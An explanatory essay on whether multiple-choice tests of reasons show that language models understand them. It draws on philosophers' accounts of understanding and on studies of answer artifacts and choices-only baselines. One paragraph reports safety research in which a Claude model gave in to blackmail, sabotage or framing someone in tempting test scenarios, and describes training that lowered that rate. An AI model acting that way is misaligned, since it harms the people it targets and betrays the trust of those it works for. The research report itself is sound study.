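# Can multiple-choice tests show that an AI model understands reasons?

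## What would show that a model grasps a reason?

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways to measure what a large language model (a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learns from a huge body of text to produce its own) can do. The tester writes questions, lists possible answers to each, and counts how often the model picks the right one. Most of these tests ask for facts or solutions, but some ask for reasons, such as why an answer is correct, why an event happened, or why an action is wrong. A model that scores well on questions about reasons may understand them, or it may have learned to rule out implausible options or recognize patterns in how people write correct answers. To tell these possibilities apart, we need some idea of what it means to understand a reason. Philosophers were debating that question long before anyone asked it about machines.

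### How a forced-choice item works

In a forced-choice test, usually multiple choice, the model must pick from options that the tester supplies. Each question, or item, has one option marked correct in the answer key and several wrong ones, called distractors. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the model must choose where he might go from a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment or a roadblock. The correct option in the key is "populated areas". Nwadike and colleagues point out that the strong association between "people" and "populated areas" can be enough to find that option, without any intermediate reasoning.

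A reason-selection item is a forced-choice question whose options are reasons. Testers score it like any other. A model that guesses blindly among k options will get 1/k of the items right on average, so a raw accuracy of 50% means something quite different on a two-option test and on a five-option one. The chance-corrected score removes that difference:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

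With the correction for guessing, blind guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect result scores 1. An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.60 with four options and 0.40 with two. Luck can still affect scores on short tests. On 100 four-option items, a blind guesser will usually get between 17 and 33 right, and 33 right gives a corrected score of about 0.1.

The formula assumes that, on every item, a model either knows the answer or has no idea and guesses blindly. If the model knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses among the k options on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the chance-corrected score, which equals the share of items the model knows only if the assumption holds.

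Real test takers have partial knowledge. On a four-option item, a model may be able to rule out some wrong options without being able to say anything in favor of the right one. If it rules out one wrong option and guesses among the remaining three, its expected accuracy is 33% and its corrected score is 0.11. Ruling out two raises these to 50% and 0.33. Ruling out all three gives a corrected score of 1, but the model still may not know why the remaining option is right. The correction for guessing doesn't remove the benefit of this elimination, or of an artifact, which is a pattern in how people wrote the test that reveals the right option. Researchers look for artifacts with a choices-only baseline, the accuracy a model reaches when it is given the options but not the question.

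### One item in four forms

A caller phones a hospital and asks whether a certain man is a patient there. The nurse who answers refuses to say. Why is the nurse right to refuse?

- A. Whether he is in the hospital is the man's private business, and he has not agreed to let the caller know.
- B. Nurses have too much to do to chat on the phone.
- C. The caller could have picked a better time to ring.
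- D. The hospital has to pay for its phone line.

The correct answer is A, but it is also the longest option and the only one that mentions the man, so a model could choose it without considering privacy. Writers of such questions often leave unintended clues like these, called artifacts.

The tester can also delete the four options and ask the question without them. The model then has to produce a free-form rationale, a reason in its own words, with nothing in the prompt to suggest privacy.

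A second language model, called a model judge, often grades the written reason. Suppose the first model writes, "Because hospitals have confidentiality rules." This is partly right, but it doesn't mention the man's own interest in who knows about his stay. The judge may use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Whether this answer passes will then depend on how the rubric treats rules that exist to protect privacy.

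Finally, the tester can change the facts so that the man has asked the nurse to tell this caller. His privacy is then no longer a reason to refuse, and a model that grasps this should answer that the nurse may tell the caller. A model that has only learned that hospital staff turn callers away will still answer that the nurse should refuse. A careful tester also tries a change that should make no difference, such as a quiet night when the nurse has nothing to do. A quiet night would change the verdict if the reason were option B, but the reason is A, so the model's answer should stay the same.

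### Understanding as a set of abilities

Someone can know why something is true just by hearing the reason from a reliable source. Many philosophers think that understanding why takes more. Alison Hills gives one of the most detailed accounts of this further requirement, which Hills calls "cognitive control", in *Understanding Why* (2015) and in earlier work on morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains the idea with Hills's example of charity. I might accept, because someone told me, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected. I would then lack the ability to work with the connection and draw a range of inferences from it.

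Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, sets out Hills's list of six abilities before attacking it. In the nurse's case, what needs explaining is that the refusal was right, and the reason is the man's privacy. Someone who understands why the refusal was right can, on Hills's account:

1. follow the explanation when another person gives it;
2. give the explanation in their own words;
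3. conclude from the facts about the man's privacy that the nurse should refuse;
4. draw the fitting conclusion in a similar case where the facts differ somewhat;
5. supply the reason on learning that the refusal was right;
6. supply the right reason for the verdict in a similar case.

Hills thinks each of these is necessary and suspects that together they are sufficient, provided the reason is the actual reason. Little in the list is specific to ethics, though it began there. Dishaw (2024) notes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that philosophers commonly treat moral understanding as one kind of understanding why. On that view, understanding why the nurse refused is like understanding why a house caught fire or an engine stalled.

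The four forms of the item call on different parts of the list.

| Form of the item | What it demands | Abilities exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the reason | Recognize the reason among four options | 1, and a weak version of 5 |
| Write the reason | Produce it with no options in view | 2 and 5 |
| Have the written reason judged | Decide whether someone else's explanation works | 2 and 5 in the writer, 1 in the judge |
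| Change the facts | Reach a verdict on the original case and on the altered one | 3 and 4, and 6 if the tester also asks why |

Picking an answer is the weakest evidence of the four. It exercises the first ability only if the model works through the explanation in option A, and there are easier ways to arrive at that option. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorization, the near-exact recall of text seen in training, from what they call comprehension, which is learned associations that survive rewording. Most people mean more than that by the word. Memorization could lead the model to option A if the item had leaked into the training data, and comprehension in this narrow sense could do so because "hospital", "patient" and "private" so often appear together.

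Writing is a harder test, but less decisive than it looks. Hills's second ability requires using one's own words, and it is hard to tell when a system trained on an enormous quantity of other people's words is doing that. Medical confidentiality, for example, is a common topic, and a model can reproduce a stock paragraph about it. Humans have a related weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil on illusions of understanding: people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how turning the pedals drives a bicycle forward, when they are badly mistaken.

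The remaining abilities, 4 and 6, concern similar cases and are the hardest to fake, because a tester can always invent a case that no one has written about. They also fit what several other philosophers say about understanding. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Stephen Grimm compares this kind of understanding to having a mental map of what depends on what, in which one can change any element and follow the effects. Changing the man's wishes and then asking about the nurse tests this ability on a small scale.

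For a model, grasping a reason can mean being able to state the link between the reason and what it explains, apply that link to new cases and see when it fails. The model doesn't need a feeling of insight to do this. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that such a feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, even in people.

### Understanding as knowledge

Paulina Sliwa denies that understanding is anything more than knowledge. In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), Sliwa argued that knowing is necessary and sufficient for understanding. In the more careful version in the 2017 article, a person understands why something is so if and only if they have a *sufficient amount* of knowledge of why it is so.

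The dispute is largely about an example from Hills. Mary has thought a great deal about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes it. According to Hills, Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong but does not understand why, because she cannot say what follows for fish, or for animals that farmers keep in better conditions. Sliwa agrees that Eleanor is worse off than Mary, but thinks this is because Eleanor knows less. Mary can tell apart many ways in which a farm might be cruel, from filthy stalls to the wrong diet, and knows which of them occur. Eleanor has only a rough idea that the animals suffer somehow. For Sliwa, how much a person knows depends on which possibilities they recognize and can exclude. How much they must know to count as understanding varies with the setting. A philosopher may count at a dinner party as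 understanding why smoking causes lung cancer, but not at a convention of lung specialists.

Sliwa's central argument comes from ordinary speech. It sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why she ought to give to charity but does not know why she ought to. If understanding could exist without knowledge, the sentence ought to sound fine. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, replies that speakers take for granted that the two go together, and that this assumption would make the sentence sound odd even if it were false. Palmira also finds a regress in Sliwa's account. To exclude the possibilities that matter in a setting, a person must know something about which ones matter there. That knowledge in turn requires excluding the possibilities that matter in its own setting, and so on. One could answer that people consider the right possibilities without first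 knowing that they are the right ones. Palmira thinks this would make understanding depend on luck in a way that fits poorly with calling it knowledge. The reply about speech seems more damaging, because it removes a motive for Sliwa's view without assuming anything about how people notice what is relevant.

Others, however, side with Sliwa. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, argues that grasping a reason is a way of knowing, not a separate psychological state. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that understanding partly consists of abilities such as constructing explanations, but argues that ordinary factual knowledge involves the same kind of ability.

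The choice between these views has some practical consequences for test design. Sliwa, for example, holds that people can understand why something is wrong without being able to put it into words. A victim of stalking before the early 1990s, when the term came into common use, might have known how she was being wronged but been unable to convey it. If Sliwa is right, failure to write a good reason does not prove a lack of understanding. This matters a good deal when testing people, but language models are rarely short of words, and the usual worry is that they may write good reasons without understanding them.

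If understanding depends on how many possibilities one can exclude, as it does on Sliwa's view, then the nurse item measures very little in its current form, because ruling out the phone bill takes almost no knowledge. Suppose the tester replaces the three weak distractors with these: the caller may intend to harm the man; the man has asked the staff to keep his stay secret; the hospital would lose business if it became known for talking. Each could be a reason to refuse in some circumstances. Rejecting them requires recognizing that the story contains no threat and no such request, and that the refusal would be right even if talking lost the hospital no business. Sliwa's view thus gives forced choice a better chance of measuring understanding than Hills's does, provided that the distractors are close to the truth and free of artifacts.

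However, a multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model would have thought of a possibility itself, only whether it excludes the possibility once it is listed. In an example from Sliwa, two friends of a dead man, one of them a doctor, hear that he died of small cell lung cancer. From this, the doctor can exclude large cell and mixed cell cancer, but the other friend cannot, having never heard of them. A multiple-choice question listing all three cancers would supply the possibilities that the second friend was missing.

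Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether you can come to understand a reason by luck. Hills imagines a school that hands out history books, all wildly inaccurate except one, which you happen to get. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills says that you understand why he was evil, even though you do not know why, because you got the accurate book by luck. Sliwa answers that if you do not know why, you do not understand why either, and that the case instead shows your general ability to think about right and wrong. The same question arises for a language model, which learns from a mix of good and bad explanations. On Hills's account, a tester can mostly ignore how the model got its reason and look at what the model can do with it, but on Sliwa's, the reason's origin matters wherever it would matter to knowledge, and no number of test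 items will reveal that origin.

Christoph Kelp's position, which Palmira discusses, is in between. He holds that someone understands why a thing is so if they know enough to make it highly likely that they would give a well-founded explanation. On his view, the written reason would be the natural test. Testing a model with changed facts gives good evidence on any of these views. Hills counts the ability to handle similar cases as part of understanding, while Sliwa treats it as an effect of knowing more, which on her view is why Mary can answer the question about fish. Either way, a model that keeps telling the nurse to refuse after the man has given his permission is missing something about privacy.

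### Knowing why and explaining oneself

If someone asks the model whether the nurse should tell the caller, and it says no, citing the man's privacy, that answer doesn't show whether the model grasps why refusing is right, or whether privacy had anything to do with its saying no.

Whether a reason is correct and whether it produced the model's answer are separate questions. The model may have said no because its training text is full of hospitals that turn callers away, and then composed a reason from what it had read about medical confidentiality. The reason would be correct, but the model's account of why it refused would be false. Or the model might say that it refused because the call came late at night, and the late hour might really have changed its answer. In that case, the model would be accurately reporting a bad reason.

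Nwadike and colleagues address both questions by proposing to assess reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes on its way to an answer, for validity and faithfulness. A trace is valid if its steps support the answer and faithful if they reflect how the model reached it. They criticize accuracy as a measure because a final answer, right or wrong, reveals little about the process that produced it.

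A reason-selection item bears only on the first question, whether the model knows why something is so. The tester has already said that the nurse was right, so the model has made no decision of its own to explain. Hills and Sliwa are also concerned with the first question. Changing the facts can help answer either question, depending on where the reason comes from. To test whether the model knows why, the tester changes the facts in the correct reason and looks at the verdict. To test whether the model explained its own answer accurately, the tester changes the facts in the reason it gave and checks whether its answer changes. Agreement between the model's stated reason and theEFFECT of changing those facts is called counterfactual consistency.

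### Reasons in safety training

There is evidence that teaching a model reasons helps its good conduct carry over to situations that no one trained it for, which matters for AI safety. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses in the training data also gave the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a *user* who faces a dilemma worked as well with 3 million tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text) as the tempting scenarios did with about 85 million.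 If Claude did not first rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate after training on these conversations was 19%. The improvement from adding reasons may not be due to the reasons alone, because the instructions to the model that wrote those responses may have changed other things too. The reasons were also part of the explanation that the user sees, so the results show that training on stated reasons changes conduct, but not that the model then acts *for* those reasons. Kutasov and colleagues raise a similar worry about their experiments in training models on documents about the principles, since a model might memorize the text without internalizing it. They found that the models that recalled the principles better also answered open-ended questions about them better and did better on the blackmail test.

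## What have multiple-choice tests of reasons found?

Researchers have built several large reason-selection tests and searched some of them for artifacts. On one, a model came close to the average human score, then dropped to chance when researchers slightly changed the items. On another, models could usually find the reason for a right answer but often missed the reasons against the wrong ones. Most of these results date from 2018 to 2023 and come from models much weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of how such tests can be flawed than of what AI can do now.

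### Picking the missing assumption

People who argue rarely spell out everything they rely on. Suppose someone claims that declawing cats should be illegal, and gives the premise that cats need their claws for defense. The premise supports the claim only if house cats have something to defend themselves against. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of assumption, which connects a premise to a claim, a "warrant."

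*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test with two warrants as the options. Each item gives a model a claim, a premise and the topic of the debate, and the model picks the warrant that makes the premise support the claim. For the cat argument, the options are that most house cats face enemies and that most don't. These are slightly unusual reason-selection items, because the options explain why a premise supports a claim.

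The arguments came from readers' comments on debates in the New York Times. Crowd workers sorted 5,000 comments by the side they took, then marked and shortened the premises. In what Habernal and colleagues call the trickiest step, workers saw a premise together with the *opposite* of the claim it was meant to support, and wrote a warrant that made the two fit. For example, cats need claws for defense, but most house cats face no enemies, so declawing should be legal. After a check removed warrants with no clear connection to the premise, workers edited each remaining one as little as possible to make it support the original claim instead. A final check that only one of the two warrants fit each argument left 1,970 items.

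This method gives the two options similar wording and makes the wrong one plausible, so a model can't rule it out as absurd, as it could the phone bill in the nurse item. But someone wrote each right option by editing a wrong one, and Habernal and colleagues suspected that the editing might leave traces. One of their baselines used a simple language model to pick the less probable of the two warrants, on the theory that a rewritten sentence might be slightly less coherent. It got 62% right on the items set aside for tuning models, but only 50% on the test items.

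The correct warrant is the one the argument needs, even if it is false. For example, one commenter argued that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, though most people drink it as children. The correct option is that milk is similar to marijuana. A model is therefore tested on following someone else's reasoning, which is the first ability on Hills's list, and gets no credit for noticing that the reasoning is bad.

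Habernal and colleagues gave ten items each to 173 people, who averaged 79.8%. Those with extensive training in logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%, while general education and familiarity with the topic made little difference. Habernal and colleagues' best model scored 56%.

### How BERT reached 77%

A year later, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. Researchers adapt BERT to a task by training it further on examples, in this case 1,210 of the arguments. Over 20 training runs, its median accuracy on the test items was 71% and its best was 77%, about three points below the human average. (Niven and Kao describe that average as the score of untrained people, but it covers all 173 participants, some of whom had training.) Niven and Kao were suspicious of these results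 because choosing between such warrants seems to take a lot of knowledge about the world, which the task doesn't supply.

They looked first for telltale words. For any given word, they counted the items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants. The share of all items where this happens is the word's coverage, c. Its productivity, p, is the share of *those* items in which the warrant containing the word is the right one. Someone who picks the warrant with the word whenever possible, and otherwise guesses, can expect this accuracy:

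accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) × 1/2

The strongest single clue was the word "not". Across the whole dataset, its coverage is 0.64 and its productivity 0.61, so the rule would get about 57% right. On the test items alone, productivity falls to 0.52 and the rule would get about 52%, so "not" alone can't explain a score of 77%. Niven and Kao found other clues in phrases such as "will not" and in common words such as "is", "do" and "are". They concluded that BERT, which relied less on "not" than simpler models did, had learned when to ignore that word and use subtler combinations.

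Next they ran a choices-only baseline, training and testing BERT on the warrants without the claim or the premise. Its best run got 71%, which is 0.42 after correction for guessing, compared with 0.54 for the best run on complete items. Niven and Kao account for the remaining six percentage points of accuracy by adding back one part at a time: the best run rose by four points with the premise and by two with the claim. This account is shaky because it uses the best of many runs, while the median fell from 67.5% on warrants alone to 57% with the premise added and 50% with the claim added.

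Niven and Kao got much stronger evidence by changing the items. Each wrong warrant would make the premise support the opposite claim, so they could add a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct option switched. One item argues that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the copy, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that ignores the claim will pick the same warrant both times and get exactly one of the two right, so it will score 50% no matter how good its clues are.

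BERT saw the claim, so it could have scored above chance, but its best run got 53% and its median run got 50.5%. The other models also scored at chance.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments, which seems right for the models they trained. If BERT had understood even a fifth of the arguments and used clues on the rest, it should have scored about 60%. Negating the claim serves much the same purpose as the patient's permission in the nurse case.

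The result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better data, because a model could do well on the original training items without using the claim. Habernal and colleagues had added opposite claims to the training data, and their own models then did no better than guessing. They suspected that the models couldn't tell apart claims that differed by little more than a "not". According to Niven and Kao, BERT does beat chance after such training, but only by using patterns that link the wording of claims to the wording of warrants.

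### Reasons for the right option and against the wrong ones

Even without artifacts, a correct answer doesn't show why a model rejected the other options. Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, built a dataset called RULE to test this. They started with 943 four-option questions from ReClor, a collection of reading questions from graduate admission exams. For each option, a crowd worker wrote one sentence explaining why it was right or wrong. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from shortly before ChatGPT, then wrote follow-up questions asking for those explanations. All the follow-ups to a question use the same four reasons as options, so a model can't do well by always picking the reason that sounds best. If one of the four reasons failed a quality check, "None of the above choices" replaces it. RULE has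 3,003 follow-ups, 785 about right options and 2,218 about wrong ones.

In one passage, Trisha complains that today's families are failing and should return to traditional values, and Jerod replies that families are good enough as they are. The original question asks what the two disagree about. The correct answer is whether the family is adequate as it is, and one wrong answer is whether it is no longer traditional. A follow-up question asks why that second answer is wrong, and the correct reason is that Trisha and Jerod agree on that point.

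Kawabata and Sugawara tested models both with no worked examples in the prompt and with five from ReClor. Random guessing would score 25% in each of the first three columns below.

| | Original question | Reason for the right option | Reasons against wrong options | Original and all follow-ups correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B, five examples | 80.3% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| InstructGPT, five examples | 71.8% | 88.4% | 57.1% | 18.2% |
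| Flan-UL2, no examples | 56.2% | 84.5% | 59.1% | 14.7% |
| People | 91.5% | 93.0% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The top model scores in the last three columns, 90.0%, 59.1% and 18.2%, come from three different models. Every model in the table comes close to people on reasons for the right option but falls well behind on reasons against the wrong ones. People's accuracy also drops between the two, but by 14 points, compared with 25 to 41 for the models.

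Two features of the study favor the people over the models. Each human answer is a majority vote of three workers, which is usually more accurate than one worker's answer. Kawabata and Sugawara also kept a follow-up question only if at least two of three earlier workers had chosen the intended answer, or if all three had chosen "None of the above choices", which then became the correct answer. This removed many of the follow-ups that people couldn't answer without doing the same for models, so the gap might be smaller on an unfiltered set. About a tenth of the human-written reasons may also be poor, judging by a sample of 50 that Kawabata and Sugawara checked.

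The models did best on the reason for the right option. If they had simply reached that option by ruling out the others, one would expect them to be good at identifying what is wrong with the others. They may instead have recognized the right option directly, without needing grounds for rejecting the rest. On Sliwa's view, lacking those grounds would be a serious gap in what they know.

InstructGPT was also no better at finding the reasons when it had answered the original question correctly. It got 64.1% of the follow-ups to those questions right, compared with 65.3% of all follow-ups. This helps explain the low figures in the last column of the table. There are 3.18 follow-ups per question on average, so if InstructGPT's errors were independent, it would get a question and all its follow-ups right about 0.718 × 0.653^3.18 of the time, or 19%. The actual figure is 18.2%. For people, the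 same calculation gives 50%, and the actual figure is 52.9%. The large gap between models and people in the last column therefore comes mostly from their difference in accuracy on single questions, compounded over several questions, and isn't separate evidence that the models are less consistent.

Training a smaller model, UnifiedQA-v2 3B, improved its accuracy on the original questions but reduced it on the follow-ups, so its answer score alone would have been misleading. Without special training, it got 45.5% of the original questions and 47.9% of the follow-ups right. After training on other ReClor questions, it got 66.8% of the original questions right, but its accuracy on the follow-ups fell to 25.3%, which is chance level. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that the model had come to rely on superficial features of ReClor's answer options.

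### What explains the gap in RULE

The follow-up questions about wrong options are often awkwardly worded. InstructGPT had to write questions asking, for example, what evidence there is that an argument does *not* make a certain mistake, and language models of that period often handled negation badly. Perhaps the models understood why an option was wrong but misread the question.

To check this, Kawabata and Sugawara dropped the follow-up questions. InstructGPT was given the passage, the original question, one of its options and the four reasons, and had to pick the reason that went with the option. It picked the right reason 89.7% of the time when the option was correct and 31.5% when the option was wrong. The gap between correct and wrong options grew from 31 points to 58 without the follow-up questions, so clumsy questions can't be the whole explanation.

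This check, which Kawabata and Sugawara call rationale alignment, doesn't show that InstructGPT had no idea why the wrong options were wrong. It had scored 57.1% on the ordinary follow-ups about wrong options, far better than 31.5%, so the wording that looked like an obstacle may have helped. InstructGPT may also have tended to pick the reason that supported the right answer, whichever option the prompt asked about. A model that always did this would answer every question about a correct option correctly and every question about a wrong option incorrectly, and InstructGPT's scores tend toward this pattern. Such a model would have misunderstood its instructions, which is different from being unable to reject a bad answer. Still, InstructGPT was given five worked examples of the task, three of them about wrong options.

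Another experiment raises doubts about the follow-ups. Kawabata and Sugawara removed the passage, leaving only the question and its options. A model shouldn't be able to explain what is wrong with a reading of a passage it hasn't seen. Yet InstructGPT's accuracy on the follow-ups fell by only 4 points without worked examples, to 58.8%, and stayed at about 70% with five examples. On the original questions, its accuracy fell by 23 points without examples and by 30 with five.

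The likely cause is overlap in wording. The instructions encouraged crowd workers to include some of the option's content in the reason they wrote, so that each reason would clearly belong to one option, and the follow-up question repeats the option too. In the example about families, both the question and the correct reason contain the words "no longer traditional", so a model could match them without knowing who Trisha and Jerod are. The high scores on reasons for right options may also be partly due to this overlap, since InstructGPT still answered 86% of those questions correctly without the passage. RULE is therefore good evidence that a model can choose the right answer without understanding the reasons for it, but a correct choice on the follow-up questions is weak evidence that the model does understand them.

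### Clues in other tests of reasons

*SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which systems had to choose the reason why a statement makes no sense. For "John put an elephant into the fridge", the choices were that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge, that both are usually white, and that an elephant cannot eat a fridge. The organizers warned the writers of the items about artifacts in advance, but the items still contained them. The best of 27 systems scored 95.0%. People scored 97.8%, though on a different set of items.

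Wang and colleagues had asked the writers to keep the three reasons similar in length and to make the wrong ones sensible and relevant. Even so, words such as "not", "no" and "cannot" were about three times as common in the correct reasons as in the wrong ones in the training data. In the more carefully checked development and test data, these words were about 40% more common in the correct reasons, which were also around 10% longer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these flaws, and repeated patterns such as one thing being bigger than another, made the task easier. The top three systems had also trained on a collection of everyday facts that the writers had used for inspiration.

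Negation is a natural clue in this test, because an easy way to say why a statement makes no sense is to deny it. Konar and colleagues (2020), who entered the contest, complained in *ANA at SemEval-2020 Task 4* that some of the human-written explanations in the data only negated the statement. If the correct option does this, a model can choose it without having any reason why the statement makes no sense.

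Clues in a test don't prove that a model depends on them. In COPA, a two-option test, some items require choosing the more plausible cause of an event, and others the more plausible effect. Only the items about causes involve reasons, and the published scores combine the two. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, found that RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, got 59.6% when trained and tested on the options alone. They then wrote a mirrored version of each training item, keeping the options but changing the event so that the wrong option became right. In one item, a woman hums because she is in a good mood, and in the mirrored version she trembles because she is nervous. Each option is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

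Training on the mirrored set lowered BERT's overall accuracy on the test only slightly, from 76.5% to 74.5%, and raised RoBERTa's from 87.7% to 89.0%. Before, BERT got 84% of the items that a model could solve from the options alone and 72% of the others. Afterward, it got between 74% and 75% of each group. The comparison with the warrants is not exact, since Kavumba and colleagues mirrored only the training items and tested on the original ones. But BERT did about as well after training without its easiest clues, which suggests that its score on COPA did not come entirely from artifacts.

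A choices-only baseline cannot detect clues that lie in the match between the question and an option. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa still got 78% of COPA questions right after the words within each option were shuffled. For a question about a broken toe, a scrambled option that mentions a hammer and a foot is still a better match than one that mentions a sock. Some of these associations are useful knowledge about the world, but a model that succeeds this way is relying on associated words rather than a stated cause.

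Visual Commonsense Reasoning has the same weakness. A model is given a picture, answers a question about it, and then picks a rationale for the correct answer from four options. In *From Recognition to Cognition*, Zellers and colleagues (2018) built the test so that each correct answer also appears exactly three times as a wrong answer to other questions. Since each question has four options, an answer's wording alone doesn't indicate whether it is right. But an answer written for one picture still tends to fit that picture's question better than an answer taken from another picture.

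Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, measured this using the tags, such as "[person1]", that identify people in the pictures. In 65.2% of the items about rationales, the correct option shared the most tags with the question. Shared tags are therefore a useful clue, though a model that only counted them wouldn't necessarily score 65%, because options can tie. Ye and Kovashka then made the clue misleading by replacing tags in the correct options with pronouns and putting the question's tags into the wrong options. The accuracy of four recent models fell significantly. Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar style of the new options, and changing who a wrong option is about could occasionally make it true. But when Ye and Kovashka looked for the single word in each option whose removal hurt the models' performance most,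 they mostly found repeated words, pronouns and verb tenses, which have little to do with why something in a picture happened.

Later work on the same test reached similar conclusions. According to *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024), models tend to rely on the text and neglect the picture, especially when they choose rationales. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which an early model answered correctly but then picked a wrong rationale that repeated more of the question's words. Low scores on reasons can be just as misleading. In another example from the same paper, a newer model lost credit for a rationale that did explain the answer but wasn't the one in the key.

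### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these tests, but recent results provide little evidence about whether models understand reasons. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks about arguments, including the original choice between two warrants. That task belongs to a group of five reasoning tasks, on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best of the eleven models tested. Its average macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each possible label equal weight, was 0.56. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered this to 0.47. Because the group also includes harder tasks, such as sorting fallacies into 13 types, we can't work out from the average how often GPT-4.1 picked the right warrant, or compare the average with BERT's 77%. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

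*MMCOMET* (2026) presents a large database of everyday knowledge meant to help models interpret images, and illustrates its effect with examples from Visual Commonsense Reasoning. In these examples, models without the database typically picked rationales that mentioned prominent features. There are only six examples, chosen for illustration, so they can't show how common the problem is.

There appear to be no choices-only baselines for current models on these reason-selection tests, even on the warrant test, where the original experiment with BERT showed that one was needed. Wang and colleagues counted the clues in their competition data but gave no score for a system that saw only the three reasons. A current model might well get nearly all the original warrant items right, but without its scores on the warrants alone and on the negated claims, we couldn't tell whether it had followed the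 arguments or used the same clues as BERT more skillfully. The items have also been public since 2018, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

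## How often can the right option be found without the question?

Researchers have hidden the question on many multiple-choice tests besides the few about reasons. Models usually beat chance from the options alone, and on some tests they get most items right. Nearly all of these tests ask for answers, such as a fact, the solution to a problem or the most likely next event, so we can only infer from the results how often models could find the right option this way on tests of reasons.

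### Two ways to hide the question

The quicker way to get a choices-only baseline is to prompt a model. The tester deletes the question from each item and keeps the lettered options. The prompt starts with a few solved examples, each a set of options followed by the letter of the right one. The model then picks a letter for a new set. The tester compares the model's accuracy over the whole test with chance, or with a majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the letter that is right most often.

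The other way is to train a classifier, as Niven and Kao did when they trained BERT on warrants alone. The tester removes the questions and splits the items into two sets. The classifier learns to pick the right options in one set, and its accuracy on the other set is the baseline. It can learn from thousands of items how the right options in this test tend to differ from the wrong ones, while a prompted model has only a few examples and what it learned about the world and about tests in earlier training.

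A model's preference for one answer letter can distort either kind of score. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on a Ukrainian exam for judges. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 29.2% of the four-option items right. Most of its margin over the 25% expected by chance came from a preference for A. It answered A 92% of the time, and A was right on 29% of the items. Subtracting the score this preference alone would produce leaves half a percentage point.

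Ovcharov also ran a check that needs no such subtraction, putting the right option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choice doesn't depend on what the options say, it picks position *j* with a fixed probability q_j. Its accuracy when the right option is in position *j* is then q_j, and the four accuracies add up to 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 they added up to 2.01, so its choices clearly depended on the content of the options.

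### What four models did with the options alone

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) was the first paper to show that language models can score well without the question after seeing only a few examples in the prompt. It tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2, all much weaker than today's models, with 5 to 25 solved examples per prompt. The three tests used have four options per item. ARC contains science questions from school exams, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

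The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The best result was Llama 2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, which is 0.45 after correction for guessing. Larger versions of Llama 2 did better than smaller ones.

Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations, starting with memorization. They gave the models the question but made the options useless, by leaving them blank, removing them or replacing all four with the right answer. A model could give the correct letter only if it remembered the letter from training. The models beat the majority baseline only once, and barely, so they had probably not memorized the letters. However, a model that had memorized the *text* of the right answers would also have failed this test, even though it could have recognized those answers among the original options.

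Next, Balepur and colleagues tested whether the models were judging the options separately or comparing them. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, for example, the even number stands out only by comparison. They showed the models one option at a time, still without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. To compare the results with ordinary multiple choice, they assumed that a model would guess among the options it had called true. A model that called three options true, including the right one, scored 1/3 on that item. It scored 0 if it called only wrong options true, and 1/4 if it called every option false.

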